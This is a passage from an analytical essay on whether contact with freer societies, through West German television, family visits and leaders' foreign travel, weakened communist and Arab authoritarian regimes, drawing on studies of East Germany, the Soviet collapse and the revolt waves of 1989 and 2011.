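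In May 1989 Hungary began opening its border with Austria. Thousands of East Germans on holiday there escaped across it that summer, and others occupied West German embassies in Prague, Warsaw and Budapest. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018) recounts that people who had applied for exit visas led most of the first protests that autumn, chanting "We want out". Others replied "We're staying here", which activists in Leipzig later told Hirschman could mean either that they were staying although they didn't like it, or that the government would not get rid of them. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counted demonstrations on thirteen consecutive Mondays, the largest of which drew more than 300,000 people on 6 November, three days before the Wall opened.

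In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) used these events to revise his theory. For most of East Germany's history exit had weakened voice, but in 1989 the two combined to bring down the regime. One difference was that in 1989 people could see others leaving. During the wave of 1984, a Protestant bishop had complained that people were leaving secretly and silently, so that few beyond their neighbours knew how many had gone.

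Hirschman's account supports the idea that a free neighbour endangers a regime, but it also shows that much else had to happen. West Germany had already been richer and freer for decades when Hungary's communist government let East Germans through to it in 1989.

### Television and loyalty

East German leaders at first treated West German television as a serious threat. After 1961, squads from the party's youth organization tore down hundreds of roof aerials that pointed west. This was so unpopular that the leaders soon gave up, and by the 1980s between 85 and 90 per cent of the population watched West German television regularly. The main exceptions were the area around Dresden in the south-east, which other East Germans called the "valley of the clueless", and part of the Baltic coast in the north-east.

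Many scholars assumed that the nightly comparison with life in the West wore away East Germans' loyalty to the regime. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, tested this with a formerly classified survey. An East German youth research institute had questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts between November 1988 and February 1989. Respondents put their unmarked forms in a sealed urn. The survey asked, among other things, whether they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, felt closely attached to East Germany, and agreed with how the state exercised power.

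Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not settle the matter, because people who already disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead. In the Dresden district 64 per cent of respondents never watched West German television, against 2 per cent in the other seven districts. In its simplest form, their estimate is

effect of watching = (average support where there was reception − average support in Dresden) / (share watching where there was reception − share watching in Dresden)

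The denominator, about 0.62, corrects for the fact that some people in Dresden managed to watch West German television and a few people elsewhere chose not to.

People who watched because they could receive the signal were more loyal. After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupation and other factors, Kern and Hainmueller found that watching raised support by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale. They describe this as an increase of 11 to 15 per cent, but relative to the average answers, which lay between 2.7 and 3.0, it is closer to 7 to 9 per cent. They may have been counting from the bottom of the scale. The effect is modest either way, but most scholars expected the opposite.

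Kern and Hainmueller think the reason is escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and West German films and shows made dull evenings more bearable. Watching raised people's satisfaction with their leisure by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale. It may also have put some viewers off the West by showing them unemployment and crime. Viewers' attachment to West Germany fell by 0.17 to 0.19 points, but that result could be due to chance.

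Visa applications follow the same pattern. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average of the eight districts. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year from 1985 to 1988, while counties with at least some reception averaged 2.82. But reception cannot have been the only factor, because East Berlin had excellent reception and the second-highest rate, 11.8, while Schwerin, which also had reception, had the lowest, 2.4.

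Some local officials had reached Kern and Hainmueller's conclusion before them. When postal authorities ordered the small town of Weissenberg to dismantle an illegal satellite dish, its mayor and party officials objected that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their visa applications. The officials had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted to keep the dish, but in August 1988 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, removed nearly all restrictions on private dishes.

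People in Dresden complained to the authorities that they could not get West German television, which nearly everyone else in East Germany could watch. Their lower loyalty may partly have been resentment at being worse off than people in Leipzig. If so, the Dresden result is weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody in the country had been able to watch.

### Television and the protests of 1989

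People who were loyal in a quiet winter would not necessarily obey in a crisis. West German news reported the demonstrations of 1989, which East German news at first ignored. West German television could therefore have shown East Germans that others were ready to protest, as Kuran's model requires.

In *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, Kern (2011) matched counties without West German television to similar counties that had it and found no evidence that television helped protest spread. A graph in *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, shows that protests spread along similar curves in both groups.

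Kern later repeated the test on better data with Charles Crabtree and David Darmofal, as described in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They calculated signal strength from the terrain and the position of each transmitter rather than relying on old reception maps, and this moved several counties from one group to the other. They compared 2,734 protest events from September 1989 to March 1990, mostly from police and secret-police records, and adjusted for more than 20 differences between counties. Reception still made no detectable difference. The result was the same when they looked only at the first protest in each county, and when they allowed television to matter more before the Wall opened than after.

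Radio seems to have had no more effect on the uprising of June 1953, which observers on both sides had attributed to RIAS, the American station in Berlin. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff compared towns with stronger and weaker signals and found no evidence that the broadcasts had spread the revolt. They think people were more likely to have heard about it from people they knew.

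The effects of missing West German television news in 1989 are difficult to study in Dresden, because residents did not need television to learn that people were leaving. In early October, trains carrying refugees from the Prague embassy to West Germany passed through the city, and crowds who hoped to board them fought with police at the station.

West German television did change what East German viewers thought of their own government's news. Gläßel and Paula (2020) combined 17,551 ratings of East German state media, from weekly surveys, with a daily record of West German news coverage. In the weeks before the revolution, state news concealed or falsified the emigration crisis, and people who could check it against West German reports strongly disapproved. This is some of the best support for Arendt's claim that leaked facts threaten a regime built on fictions. In *Sometimes Less Is More*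 (2019), a summary of the study for the AJPS website, Gläßel and Paula conclude that autocrats are right to fear outside information. Their data do not quite show this, since people can despise state news without protesting or leaving the country.

Their finding is compatible with Kern and Hainmueller's. West German television may have made life more tolerable in ordinary years, when people watched it mostly for entertainment, but angered them when their government was lying about something they cared about.

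### Tastes, beliefs and informers

Other researchers have used the same gap in reception to ask whether viewers adopted Western tastes and beliefs. Leonardo Bursztyn and Davide Cantoni (2016) examined household spending in 1993 and 1998, when all Germans could watch the same channels. They found that former viewers spent no more in total than other East Germans but spent more of their money on heavily advertised products, according to the summary in *Media content's role in the making of a democrat* (Friehe, Müller and Neumeier, 2017). Friehe and colleagues also cite Hyll and Schneider (2013), who found that East Germans with reception had higher material aspirations while the regime still existed. So people probably did compare their lives with what they saw on television, even if this did not make them less loyal.

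Tanja Hennighausen (2015) found that West German television had a lasting effect on beliefs. Hornuf, Rieger and Hartmann (2019), in *Can Television Reduce Xenophobia?*, report that she used a large household survey and found former viewers more inclined to think that success in life depends on effort rather than luck. Hornuf and colleagues themselves found that regions that had received West German television gave fewer votes to far-right parties between 1994 and 2017. Friehe and colleagues found that these regions had higher turnout and fewer votes for extremist parties in the 1990s, although the difference in votes for the extreme left disappeared towards the end of the decade.

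All these findings depend on the same few places. *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* (Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka, 2026) counts 25 of 215 counties as lacking reception, in two clusters. It estimates that reception reduced murders and arson attacks against foreigners in the early 1990s by about 1.9 per 100,000 residents, more than the average rate of 1.7. The paper tests many alternative explanations, including regional differences in the economic shock of reunification. But if people around Dresden differed from other East Germans for some unmeasured reason, each of these studies would attribute that difference to television.

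The regime's response may also have hidden some of West German television's effects. In *The Price of Collaboration*, Piotrowska (2020) studied informers for the Stasi, the East German secret police. She reasoned that if West German television made people less willing to inform and the Stasi more eager to recruit them, the Stasi would have to pay informers more, but their number could rise or fall. She found that informers in areas with reception received rewards worth about 70 marks a year more than informers elsewhere, roughly the price of an annual East German television subscription.

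Seventy marks a year was a modest expense, and viewers with higher material aspirations might have asked for more money whatever they thought of socialism. But Piotrowska's argument affects how to interpret the studies of protest. If television made people more rebellious and the Stasi watched them more closely in response, the two effects could cancel out, and a researcher counting demonstrations would then find that television made no difference.

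### Visits from the West

Stegmann studied another kind of exposure, meeting West Germans in person. In 1972 the East German government agreed to make it easier for West Germans to visit family and friends, and it simplified the procedure further for districts near the border. He compared districts just inside the area with the simpler procedure to districts just outside it, all of which could receive West German television. The two groups had not differed significantly in their votes in 1946, their protests in the 1953 uprising or their party membership before the policy began.

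Districts inside the zone had 13.5 per cent more visitors. In 1989 they had 25 per cent more days of protest, and in the free election of March 1990 the renamed Communist party's vote share was 9.6 per cent lower there. The party won 16.4 per cent nationally, so the difference would be about one and a half percentage points. People inside the zone were also less likely to approve of dutiful behaviour, which the regime had constantly praised in its newspaper.

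The effect on protest is surprisingly large for such a small increase in visits, although the additional visits continued for 17 years. To check whether the result was an accident of geography, Stegmann repeated the calculation for 500 similar imaginary zones. Few of them produced differences as large as the real one. If he is right, visits from relatives did more to undermine the regime than years of West German television. A visitor can answer questions about wages and rents, and relatives probably trust one another more than they trust a broadcaster.

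Stegmann's result supports Caplan's general point that personal contact with a freer society can be demoralizing, although Caplan's argument depends on officials who travel and Stegmann studied ordinary people who received guests. The result also suggests that a government would gain more by restricting visitors than by jamming broadcasts.

### What the comparisons leave out

None of the television studies measures the effect of having a free neighbour, because people around Dresden also knew that West Germany existed and was richer. Western radio reached the entire country, as Meyen and Scheu (2011) point out in *The role of external broadcasting in a closed political system*. East Germany's 6.6 million households received about 25 million parcels a year from the West, or nearly four per household. In a 2018 survey, about two-thirds of East Germans said they had friends or relatives in the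 West before reunification. People in Dresden also applied to move to West Germany at the highest rate in the survey districts, which they would hardly have done if they had not known about life there.

Comparing Leipzig, where people could watch West German television, with Dresden, where they could not, measures only the additional effect of seeing West Germany on television. Kern and Hainmueller found that it made people slightly more loyal to the East German regime. Knowing about West Germany at all could still have greatly reduced their loyalty, but no comparison within East Germany can measure that effect, because people in every part of the country knew about the West.

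Comparing regions also misses any effect that television had on the whole country. On 9 November 1989 a Politburo member, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly announced at a televised press conference that new travel rules would take effect immediately. That evening *Tagesthemen*, a West German news programme, reported that the gates of the Wall were wide open while they were still shut. *Medialization in Opposing Systems* (2019) describes how East Berliners who heard this went to the checkpoints and demanded to be let through. The border opened that night for people from Dresden as well as Berlin, so a study comparing the two cities would find no effect, even though television had helped to bring about the most important event of the revolution.

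The studies count against the simple belief, held by many Western governments during the Cold War, that the more people see of a free society, the less they will support their own rulers. They do not refute the claim that a free neighbour destabilizes a totalitarian regime. Kern and Hainmueller's respondents were also mostly young, and they answered a few months before the crisis began.

The Berlin Wall is weaker evidence than it seems that free societies destabilize totalitarian regimes by their example, though people often cite it first. It shows that many East Germans preferred the West and that their rulers could not do without them. But a doctor who moved to Hamburg for a higher salary might have had no objection to one-party rule, so emigration could cause a shortage of doctors without a loss of faith in the regime. The Wall solved the shortage, but people could still compare the two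 societies every night on television. The regime then lasted another 28 years, with Soviet troops stationed in the country. Loyalty may have been declining unseen for much of that time, but the Wall is not evidence that it was.

Changes in West Germany's fortunes are a more direct test because they alter the example itself, not just people's view of it. A *British Journal of Political Science* article, summarized in PoliSciData's *Why Did East Germany Deter Emigration Through Imprisonment?*, used records for different occupations and found that East German authorities imprisoned more people for trying to leave when prospects in West Germany improved. More people may have been trying to escape, or the police may have become stricter, but in either case West German prosperity made it harder to keep people in. This is good evidence that the example attracted people, though it concerns leaving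 the country rather than revolting.

West Germany was also unusually attractive compared with the free neighbours of other regimes, because it regarded East Germans as its own citizens. Anyone who got across the border could settle and work there at once.

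## Whether Soviet leaders lost belief by looking abroad

Caplan's version of the argument requires only a few thousand officials to lose faith, so the opinions of East German television viewers can neither confirm nor refute it. The Soviet Union is its best case. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last general secretary, his ally Alexander Yakovlev and his rival Boris Yeltsin had all seen the West before they dismantled the Soviet system. But most accounts of how the West affected them come from the men themselves or their aides, often written years later, when having doubted communism early reflected well on them. There is also no comparison group like Dresden, because nobody can observe what Gorbachev would have done if he had never seen the West.

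### Gorbachev's travels

Gorbachev visited western Europe several times in the 1970s, while he was a party secretary in Stavropol, a farming region in southern Russia. In his memoirs, published after the Soviet collapse, he recalls wondering why people at home lived worse than people in other developed countries.

Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later became Gorbachev's foreign-policy aide, noticed little sign of this when they travelled together in 1972. In *My Six Years With Gorbachev* (2000), he recalls that as they drove across Belgium and into the Netherlands, Gorbachev almost never looked out of the window and kept grabbing his arm to explain what needed doing in Stavropol. This is also a late recollection, but Chernyaev admired Gorbachev and shared his later sympathy for the West, so he had no obvious reason to invent a lack of curiosity.

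Better evidence comes from June 1984, when Gorbachev returned from the funeral of the Italian Communist leader Enrico Berlinguer. He told Chernyaev that however much one has learned about a thing, it is different "when you see it with your own eyes". Chernyaev recorded the remark in a dated diary entry, but he must have written part of the entry later, because it includes things a colleague told him afterwards. Gorbachev was talking about the openness of the Italian Communists and the crowd of two million at the funeral, which had impressed him, rather than about shops or elections. He concluded that Moscow should treat the Italian party with more respect.

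Gorbachev has also traced his doubts to experiences at home. In *Retrospectives at the Gorbachev Foundation*, he says he became more convinced that the country needed change as he rose in the party, though for a long time he thought it mainly needed new people. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books is convinced by his account of doubts going back to his student days. Those doubts would have begun well over a decade before his trips of the 1970s.

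Historians disagree about how far Gorbachev's views had moved by 1985. The Oxford political scientist Brown (2010), in *Gorbachev and Perestroika*, argues that Gorbachev believed the system could be reformed and was hiding how much reform he already wanted. The National Interest's *How the Soviet Union Thought Itself to Death* portrays a more orthodox man. As the party's ideology secretary, he rehabilitated Stalin's associate Molotov, and in 1986 he told a French Communist newspaper that opponents of communism had made up the concept of Stalinism. Brown can answer that an ambitious reformer would have said such things, but then we can't infer what Gorbachev believed from his public statements.

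Brown (2021), in *Mikhail Gorbachev*, describes Gorbachev moving, once in office, from reform communism to something like western European social democracy in the second half of the 1980s. His favourite foreign head of government was Felipe González, Spain's Socialist prime minister, and he admired the West German and Scandinavian economies. Regular conversations with people like González may have influenced him more than what he saw from a car in 1972. They can't have made him start reforming, but they could have affected how far he went.

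Gorbachev also took ideas from the West that had nothing to do with prosperity. In a 2021 article in Russia in Global Affairs, he traced his foreign policy to Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell, the anti-war movements of the 1950s and 1960s, and the Swedish politician Olof Palme's commission on common security. All of them were worried about nuclear war. A reader of Russell could want disarmament and still think communism was the better system.

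### Yakovlev and the institutes

Yakovlev, who became the strongest advocate of reform in Gorbachev's Politburo, knew the West much better. He spent 1958–59 at Columbia University on one of the first Soviet-American student exchanges and was ambassador to Canada from 1973 to 1983. The year at Columbia did not make him admire the United States, and he later wrote several books attacking its foreign policy. His decade in Canada is a more plausible influence. But the party had sent him there as punishment for publishing an article against Russian nationalism, so he was already out of step with his colleagues when he arrived.

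Gorbachev toured Canadian farms in May 1983, and he and Yakovlev later recalled long, frank talks there about what was wrong at home. Within months, Yakovlev was back in Moscow running a leading research institute. The evidence for what he did next is firmer than the evidence for his motives. After a newspaper printed a neo-Stalinist manifesto in March 1988, he wrote the Politburo paper that *Pravda* used as the basis for its reply.

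Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) follows a group of officials and scholars in research institutes that the Soviet government founded in the 1950s and 1960s. They could read foreign material closed to other citizens, and many of them met Westerners during the détente of the 1970s. They gradually came to think of their country as a member of the international community rather than the leader of a world revolution. Gorbachev sought some of them out from 1979 and promoted them after 1985. English used Foreign Ministry archives and conducted nearly 400 interviews, but a review in the Catholic magazine *America* finds that he relies too heavily on memoirs and doesn't prove that particular people or ideas produced particular policies.

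Yale Richmond, a retired American diplomat, makes a similar case for student and cultural exchanges in *Cultural Exchange and the Cold War* (2003). Tens of thousands of Soviet citizens visited the United States through such programmes. With so many visitors, finding future reformers among them doesn't establish whether visitors were more likely to become reformers than colleagues who never went.

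Some of the officials who knew the West best saw that the Soviet Union compared badly with it, but would still have left the system alone. Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister for 28 years, had spent most of the 1940s in Washington and New York and remained a hard-liner. A former Soviet diplomat recalls in *Russia in Global Affairs* that in January 1986 his colleague Oleg Grinevsky told him there had been no point in launching reform. Grinevsky knew the country was lagging behind, but thought things "could have simmered for a long time". Another colleague, Yuli Kvitsinsky, lamented the loss of East Germany.

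### Yeltsin in the supermarket

Yeltsin's visit to a Houston supermarket is the most famous of these stories, and the only one with a report from the time. On 16 September 1989, after touring the Johnson Space Center, he stopped at a branch of Randall's. Two days later The Battalion (1989), a Texas student newspaper, printed an Associated Press story in which he looked over the fish and meat and said, "Even the Politburo doesn't have this choice." According to the Houston Chronicle, as quoted by PJ Media, he told his companions there would be a revolution if Soviet people saw such shops. In his autobiography, published the next year, he wrote that he had felt sick with despair for the Soviet people.

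Yeltsin's astonishment is therefore well documented, but the claim that it changed his politics is not. That claim comes partly from a later recollection by his aide Lev Sukhanov, which O'Malley reproduces in *Quote of the day*. Sukhanov thought it "quite likely" that the last prop of Yeltsin's Bolshevik consciousness collapsed after Houston. The blog post *How Randall's grocery store ended the Cold War* (2013) repeats a stronger claim from Richmond, who quotes the political analyst Lilia Shevtsova as saying that Yeltsin became a reformer after the visit.

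The dates count against Shevtsova's account. In October 1987, nearly two years before he visited Houston, Yeltsin gave the speech to the Central Committee that led to his removal as head of the Moscow party. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Populist Speaks His Mind* quotes him blaming past defeats partly on the concentration of power in one pair of hands. In March 1989 he won about 90 per cent of the vote in Moscow by campaigning against the privileges of party bosses. That summer he joined a parliamentary group led informally by the human-rights activist Andrei Sakharov. His remark in the supermarket about the Politburo also fits his campaign, because he was comparing the shop with what Soviet leaders kept for themselves.

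In *Boris Yeltsin*, the political scientist McFaul thinks resentment and opportunity better explain Yeltsin's turn to liberal ideas. Gorbachev had humiliated Yeltsin in public, and Yeltsin needed allies. Nationalists and neo-communists had won few votes, while the democrats had an organization and needed a popular leader. McFaul calls Yeltsin's embrace of liberal ideas tactical and limited. A review in The New York Review of Books describes Yeltsin's autobiography as largely a narrative of revenge. His visit to Houston may still have influenced the kind of economy he wanted, since in 1990 he took a more radical line than Gorbachev on free prices and private property, though that too could have been a way to outflank Gorbachev.

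### Decline and the rival

Soviet leaders may have changed course because they could no longer afford the old one. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) makes the fullest case for this. Soviet growth slowed steadily from 1960 and then halved between 1975 and 1980. Even on the CIA's figures, which many economists think too generous, the Soviet economy was never more than 57 per cent the size of the American one. Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. The Soviet Union was also paying rising subsidies to eastern Europe, and it was cut off from the foreign investment and alliances between firms that were speeding up technological change elsewhere.

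Some of their best evidence concerns leaders who were not Westernizers. Politburo transcripts from 1980 to 1984 contain many worried remarks about the country's relative power. In 1980–81, Brezhnev's Politburo decided against sending troops into Poland because it judged the burden too great. Gorbachev, by contrast, began by planning to increase military spending and escalating the war in Afghanistan. He adopted radical foreign policies only around 1988, after his attempt to accelerate the economy had failed. This sequence is hard to explain if his travels in the 1970s had already converted him.

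English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objected that Brooks and Wohlforth neglected the influence of Gorbachev's reformers. They replied that he misunderstood their research design. On the book site Rorotoko, Brown makes the more damaging point that the United States was clearly stronger in the 1950s and 1960s, yet Soviet leaders kept tight control of eastern Europe and expanded their influence elsewhere. Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that the Soviet economy was growing quickly then. But they set out to explain a retreat in foreign policy, and a government short of money can cut its army without holding free elections.

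Their explanation also depends on comparison. They describe the United States as the Soviet elite's single, unambiguous "reference group", and the elite was alarmed to be falling behind it. It is unclear whether Soviet leaders could have recognized their decline without a freer rival.

Soviet leaders would have noticed some of their country's decline even without a rival to compare it with. Growth was slower than in the 1950s, life expectancy was falling, and shortages were getting worse. Vadim Medvedev, a member of Gorbachev's Politburo, recalled assuming that industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and that real incomes had fallen. But without a rival, officials could have supposed that every industrial economy slows down eventually. The Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers in 1987, which might have looked like progress if the United States had not made 8.7 million. Competition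 with the United States and its allies also caused much of the strain, because without them the Soviet Union would not have needed to spend so much on defence.

It is less clear that the rival had to be free. Brooks and Wohlforth compare the Soviet Union with Britain before the First World War, whose politicians were consumed by self-doubt when their economy grew 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than Germany's. Imperial Germany was no freer than Britain. Any faster-growing competitor can make a government worry about its power. American freedom mattered to Soviet leaders if it caused American growth, or if they came to believe it did.

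In records from the time, Gorbachev seems to have worried mostly about Soviet power. He warned the Politburo in October 1986 that another round of the arms race would be beyond Soviet capabilities, and that Japan and West Germany might soon add their strength to America's. Living standards are more prominent in his later statements. In his farewell address of December 1991, which Quotewise reproduces, he said that Soviet people had been living much worse than people in the industrialized countries.

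### Reform, nationalism and a weak establishment

Gorbachev could have begun his political reforms without losing faith in communism. McFaul argues that he first allowed limited democracy to weaken the party officials who were blocking his economic policies. Gorbachev also had a somewhat idealized view of Lenin, especially of his last years, when the Bolsheviks tolerated private trade. A sincere Leninist could therefore have seen the reforms as a return to the original idea. Once censorship loosened, Soviet intellectuals began to examine their country's history. The National Interest argues that what they learned destroyed their belief in communism, and that the case for free markets had much less to do with it. On this account, they hardly needed to compare their country with the West to lose that belief.

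Nationalism is the best explanation of why the country broke up, but it explains less well why liberalization began. Elections in 1990 gave power to independence movements in the Baltic republics, Georgia and Armenia, and that June the Russian republic under Yeltsin declared itself sovereign. The Baltic peoples remembered their own independence between the wars and did not need a foreign example to want it back. But Brown argues that secession would never have reached the political agenda without Gorbachev's reforms. Most of the union still looked salvageable in April 1991, when the leaders of nine republics with 92.7 per cent of the population signed a joint statement with Gorbachev, as The New York Review of Books reported.

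In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), Kotkin adds that the ruling establishment was too weak to save itself. The party held the state together, and Gorbachev undermined the party without replacing it. Many of the officials who might have defended the system took its property instead. By 1984, according to Chernyaev's book, officials in Uzbekistan were falsely reporting up to 340,000 tons of cottonseed a year, and the Central Committee had received 30,000 letters from Uzbek citizens without looking into any of them. This decay did not depend on Soviet leaders seeing the West. But Kotkin, too, gives the West an important part, because socialism had promised to surpass capitalism, and the long postwar boom in the capitalist countries made that promise hard to believe.

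### Whether force would have worked

Caplan (2010) blames the collapse on half-hearted leaders. He writes that a Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have kept power by killing millions, starting with dissidents and eventually including "anyone who'd ever visited the West". Brown agrees that the choice of leader was decisive, though he describes Gorbachev much more kindly. He is sure that no other member of the 1985 Politburo would have chosen democracy.

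If they are right, the economy did not force the regime to give up. But exposure to the West could still have been a cause, because it might explain why no leader like Stalin was available in 1985. Another possible explanation is that Stalin had killed a great many party officials, which gave the survivors and their successors good reason to prefer milder leaders.

China is the nearest thing to a test. Deng Xiaoping lived in France for five years in the 1920s. In early 1979 he toured the United States and visited the Johnson Space Center, ten years before Yeltsin did. In the spring of 1989 students demanding political reform occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, opposed martial law, but Deng and other veteran leaders overruled him. On the night of 3 June troops began shooting their way into the centre of the city, killing at least several hundred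 people.

Deng had seen how rich the West was, and he responded by opening China's economy to foreign trade and investment. Within a week of the 1989 killings in Beijing, he told army commanders that this would continue. In the same speech he said it was fortunate that so many veterans of earlier storms were still alive. That supports Caplan's emphasis on ruthless leaders, and suggests that growing up inside a settled regime softens officials more than foreign travel does. According to recordings he made secretly under house arrest, Zhao came to believe that parliamentary democracy was the best system, but only after he had lost power.

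China's decision to fire on protesters in 1989 shows that leaders can know the West well and still use force. It is weaker evidence that totalitarianism survives when its leaders compare their country with the West, because Deng had by then dismantled much of Mao's control over daily life, partly to catch up with richer countries. Unlike Gorbachev, he also led a country whose economy was growing quickly under the party's rule, so he could believe that the system was worth defending.

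Foreign travel by itself therefore looks like a minor cause of the Soviet collapse. If Gorbachev had never left Stavropol in the 1970s, he would still have seen the same figures on growth and defence in 1985. The existence of a richer rival mattered far more, because it created much of the military burden and made slow growth look like failure. Without the West, Gorbachev might never have begun his reforms. But Grinevsky's view that the country could have lagged behind for a long time was not foolish, and a general secretary who shared it could probably have kept the system going for years.

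## Revolts that copied revolts in 1989 and 2011

After Gorbachev stopped defending the communist governments of eastern Europe, six of them lost their monopoly of power in 1989. In the winter of 2010–11, protests that began in a Tunisian provincial town spread across most of the Arab world, and within about a year they had brought down four rulers. The Egyptians who protested in January 2011 were copying a successful revolt in another dictatorship rather than the example of a free society. Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, rated Tunisia slightly less free than Egypt in 2010.

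### From Warsaw to Bucharest

The revolts of 1989 began in Poland. In February the government opened talks with the banned trade union Solidarity, and in June it held an election in which the opposition could compete for 35 per cent of the seats in the lower house and all the seats in a new senate. Solidarity won all but one of the seats it could contest. On 24 August the Catholic journalist Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc since the 1940s, and Soviet troops did not intervene.

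Hungary's opposition followed the Poles in negotiating at a round table, but it learned from their concessions and refused to reserve any seats for the communists. It secured a fully free election. In September the Hungarian government let East Germans leave for Austria. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the police did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and the next day Bulgaria's party leaders removed Todor Zhivkov, who had ruled for 35 years.

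Police in Prague beat student marchers on 17 November 1989, and eleven days later the Czechoslovak Communist Party agreed to give up its monopoly on power. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, who was there, joked that the change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia. Romania's revolt began on 16 December in Timişoara, a city where people could watch Yugoslav and Hungarian television. Nicolae Ceauşescu's forces killed many protesters, but the army changed sides on 22 December, and a firing squad shot Ceauşescu three days later.

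If people were learning from each other, one would expect this acceleration. By November 1989, Czechoslovaks knew that the Soviet Union would tolerate a non-communist government in Poland and that East Germany's hard-line regime had not dared to shoot protesters.

But a shared cause could also have produced the 1989 wave. Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014), in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, point out that in 1988 Gorbachev abandoned the Brezhnev doctrine, under which the Soviet Union claimed a right to intervene when a communist government was in danger. They think the eastern European regimes would probably have fallen earlier without the threat of Soviet intervention. Gleditsch and Ward, in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, agree that fear of Soviet troops had deterred reform, but also think that change in Poland and Hungary spurred change in East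 Germany and Czechoslovakia.

Both explanations can be true. Moscow's new policy applied across the bloc, which explains why no regime fell before 1989. But protesters in Prague had little reason to rely on that policy until the Poles and Hungarians had tested it, and their example helps explain why the last regimes fell so fast.

Poland and Hungary were still communist states when they set these examples. Western countries influenced events less directly. The cost of competing with them had helped persuade Gorbachev to retreat, and they influenced what people wanted afterwards. Czechs and Hungarians spoke of returning to Europe, and in March 1990 East Germans voted for parties that promised quick unification with West Germany.

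### From Tunisia to Syria

On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after an official confiscated his goods. Four weeks later Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, president for 23 years, fled the country.

| Country | Protests began | What happened to the ruler | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 17 December 2010 | Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011 | Democracy until 2021 |
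| Egypt | 25 January 2011 | Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February | Elected president, then a military coup in July 2013 |
| Yemen | Late January | Ali Abdullah Saleh agreed in November to hand over power | Civil war from 2014 |
| Bahrain | 14 February | King Hamad stayed, with the help of Saudi troops | The monarchy crushed the movement |
| Libya | 15 February | Rebels with NATO air support killed Muammar Gaddafi in October | Rival governments and a second civil war from 2014 |
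| Syria | Mid-March | Bashar al-Assad stayed until December 2024 | Thirteen years of civil war |

Egyptian activists had protested on 25 January in earlier years because it is a public holiday honouring the police, but few people had joined them. In 2011 they could point to Ben Ali's flight, and Tunisians sent them practical advice over Facebook, such as using vinegar and onions against tear gas. Egyptians took up the Tunisian chant "The people want the fall of the regime", and Syrian police arrested schoolboys in Deraa for painting those words on a wall. Bahrainis occupied the Pearl Roundabout in their capital much as Egyptians had occupied Tahrir Square. Several men in Algeria, Egypt and Mauritania copied Bouazizi by setting themselves on fire, but their deaths did not start revolutions.

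The political scientists Mark Beissinger, Amaney Jamal and Kevin Mazur used the 2011 Arab Barometer polls to study who had taken part in the revolts in Tunisia and Egypt. About 16 per cent of Tunisians and 8 per cent of Egyptians said they had. Participants in both countries were more likely to name economic demands than civil and political freedom as their main reason. These answers count against the idea that most protesters wanted above all to live in a freer political system, though the polls can't show how many Egyptians would have stayed at home without Tunisia's example.

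A shared language made the example easier to follow. According to The Global Observatory, Arab satellite channels revived a sense of common grievances, and people in different countries recognized the same corruption and heavy-handed police. It notes that Arabs had been much less receptive to Iran's 1979 revolution.

### Hasty conclusions

The political scientist Kurt Weyland argues in *The Arab Spring* (2012) that most of those who followed the Tunisians made the same mistake as people in 1848, when the fall of the French king in February set off risings across much of Europe, most of which failed. In both 1848 and 2011, he thinks, people relied on mental shortcuts. They gave one success too much weight because it was so vivid, and they overlooked differences between the country where it had happened and their own.

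Weyland's theory explains both why revolts spread within weeks, faster than anyone could have assessed a foreign army's loyalties, and why most of them went badly. If people had judged the odds carefully, there should have been fewer revolts, and a higher proportion should have succeeded.

Egypt doesn't fit his argument well, since Egyptians also hastily concluded that their regime was weak, and Mubarak was gone in 18 days. In Kuran's model of revolution, a mistaken belief that the regime is weak can become true if enough people act on it. That could happen in Egypt because the generals were willing to sacrifice Mubarak. In Bahrain and Syria, the officers came largely from the ruler's religious minority and expected to lose everything if he fell, so the protesters' optimism did not spread to the army.

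Beissinger puts more weight on methods. His 2007 article covered Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, where crowds drove out rulers between 2000 and 2005. He described a model that activists had copied from one country to the next, which combined a disputed election, a united opposition, a youth movement and large peaceful crowds. He argued that a successful example can help people win even where local conditions are rather unfavourable, but that later attempts fail more often because rulers study the example too.

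One member of Egypt's April 6 Youth Movement trained in Belgrade in 2009 with veterans of the Serbian revolt. The Serbs had received American money, so the spread that Beissinger describes was partly deliberate subversion by a foreign government and partly imitation. Protesters have kept copying one another without such help. In September 2025 young Nepalis brought down their elected government, and within weeks protesters in Madagascar were flying the cartoon pirate flag that the Nepalis had used. An army colonel took power in Madagascar in October.

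### Old rulers and expensive bread

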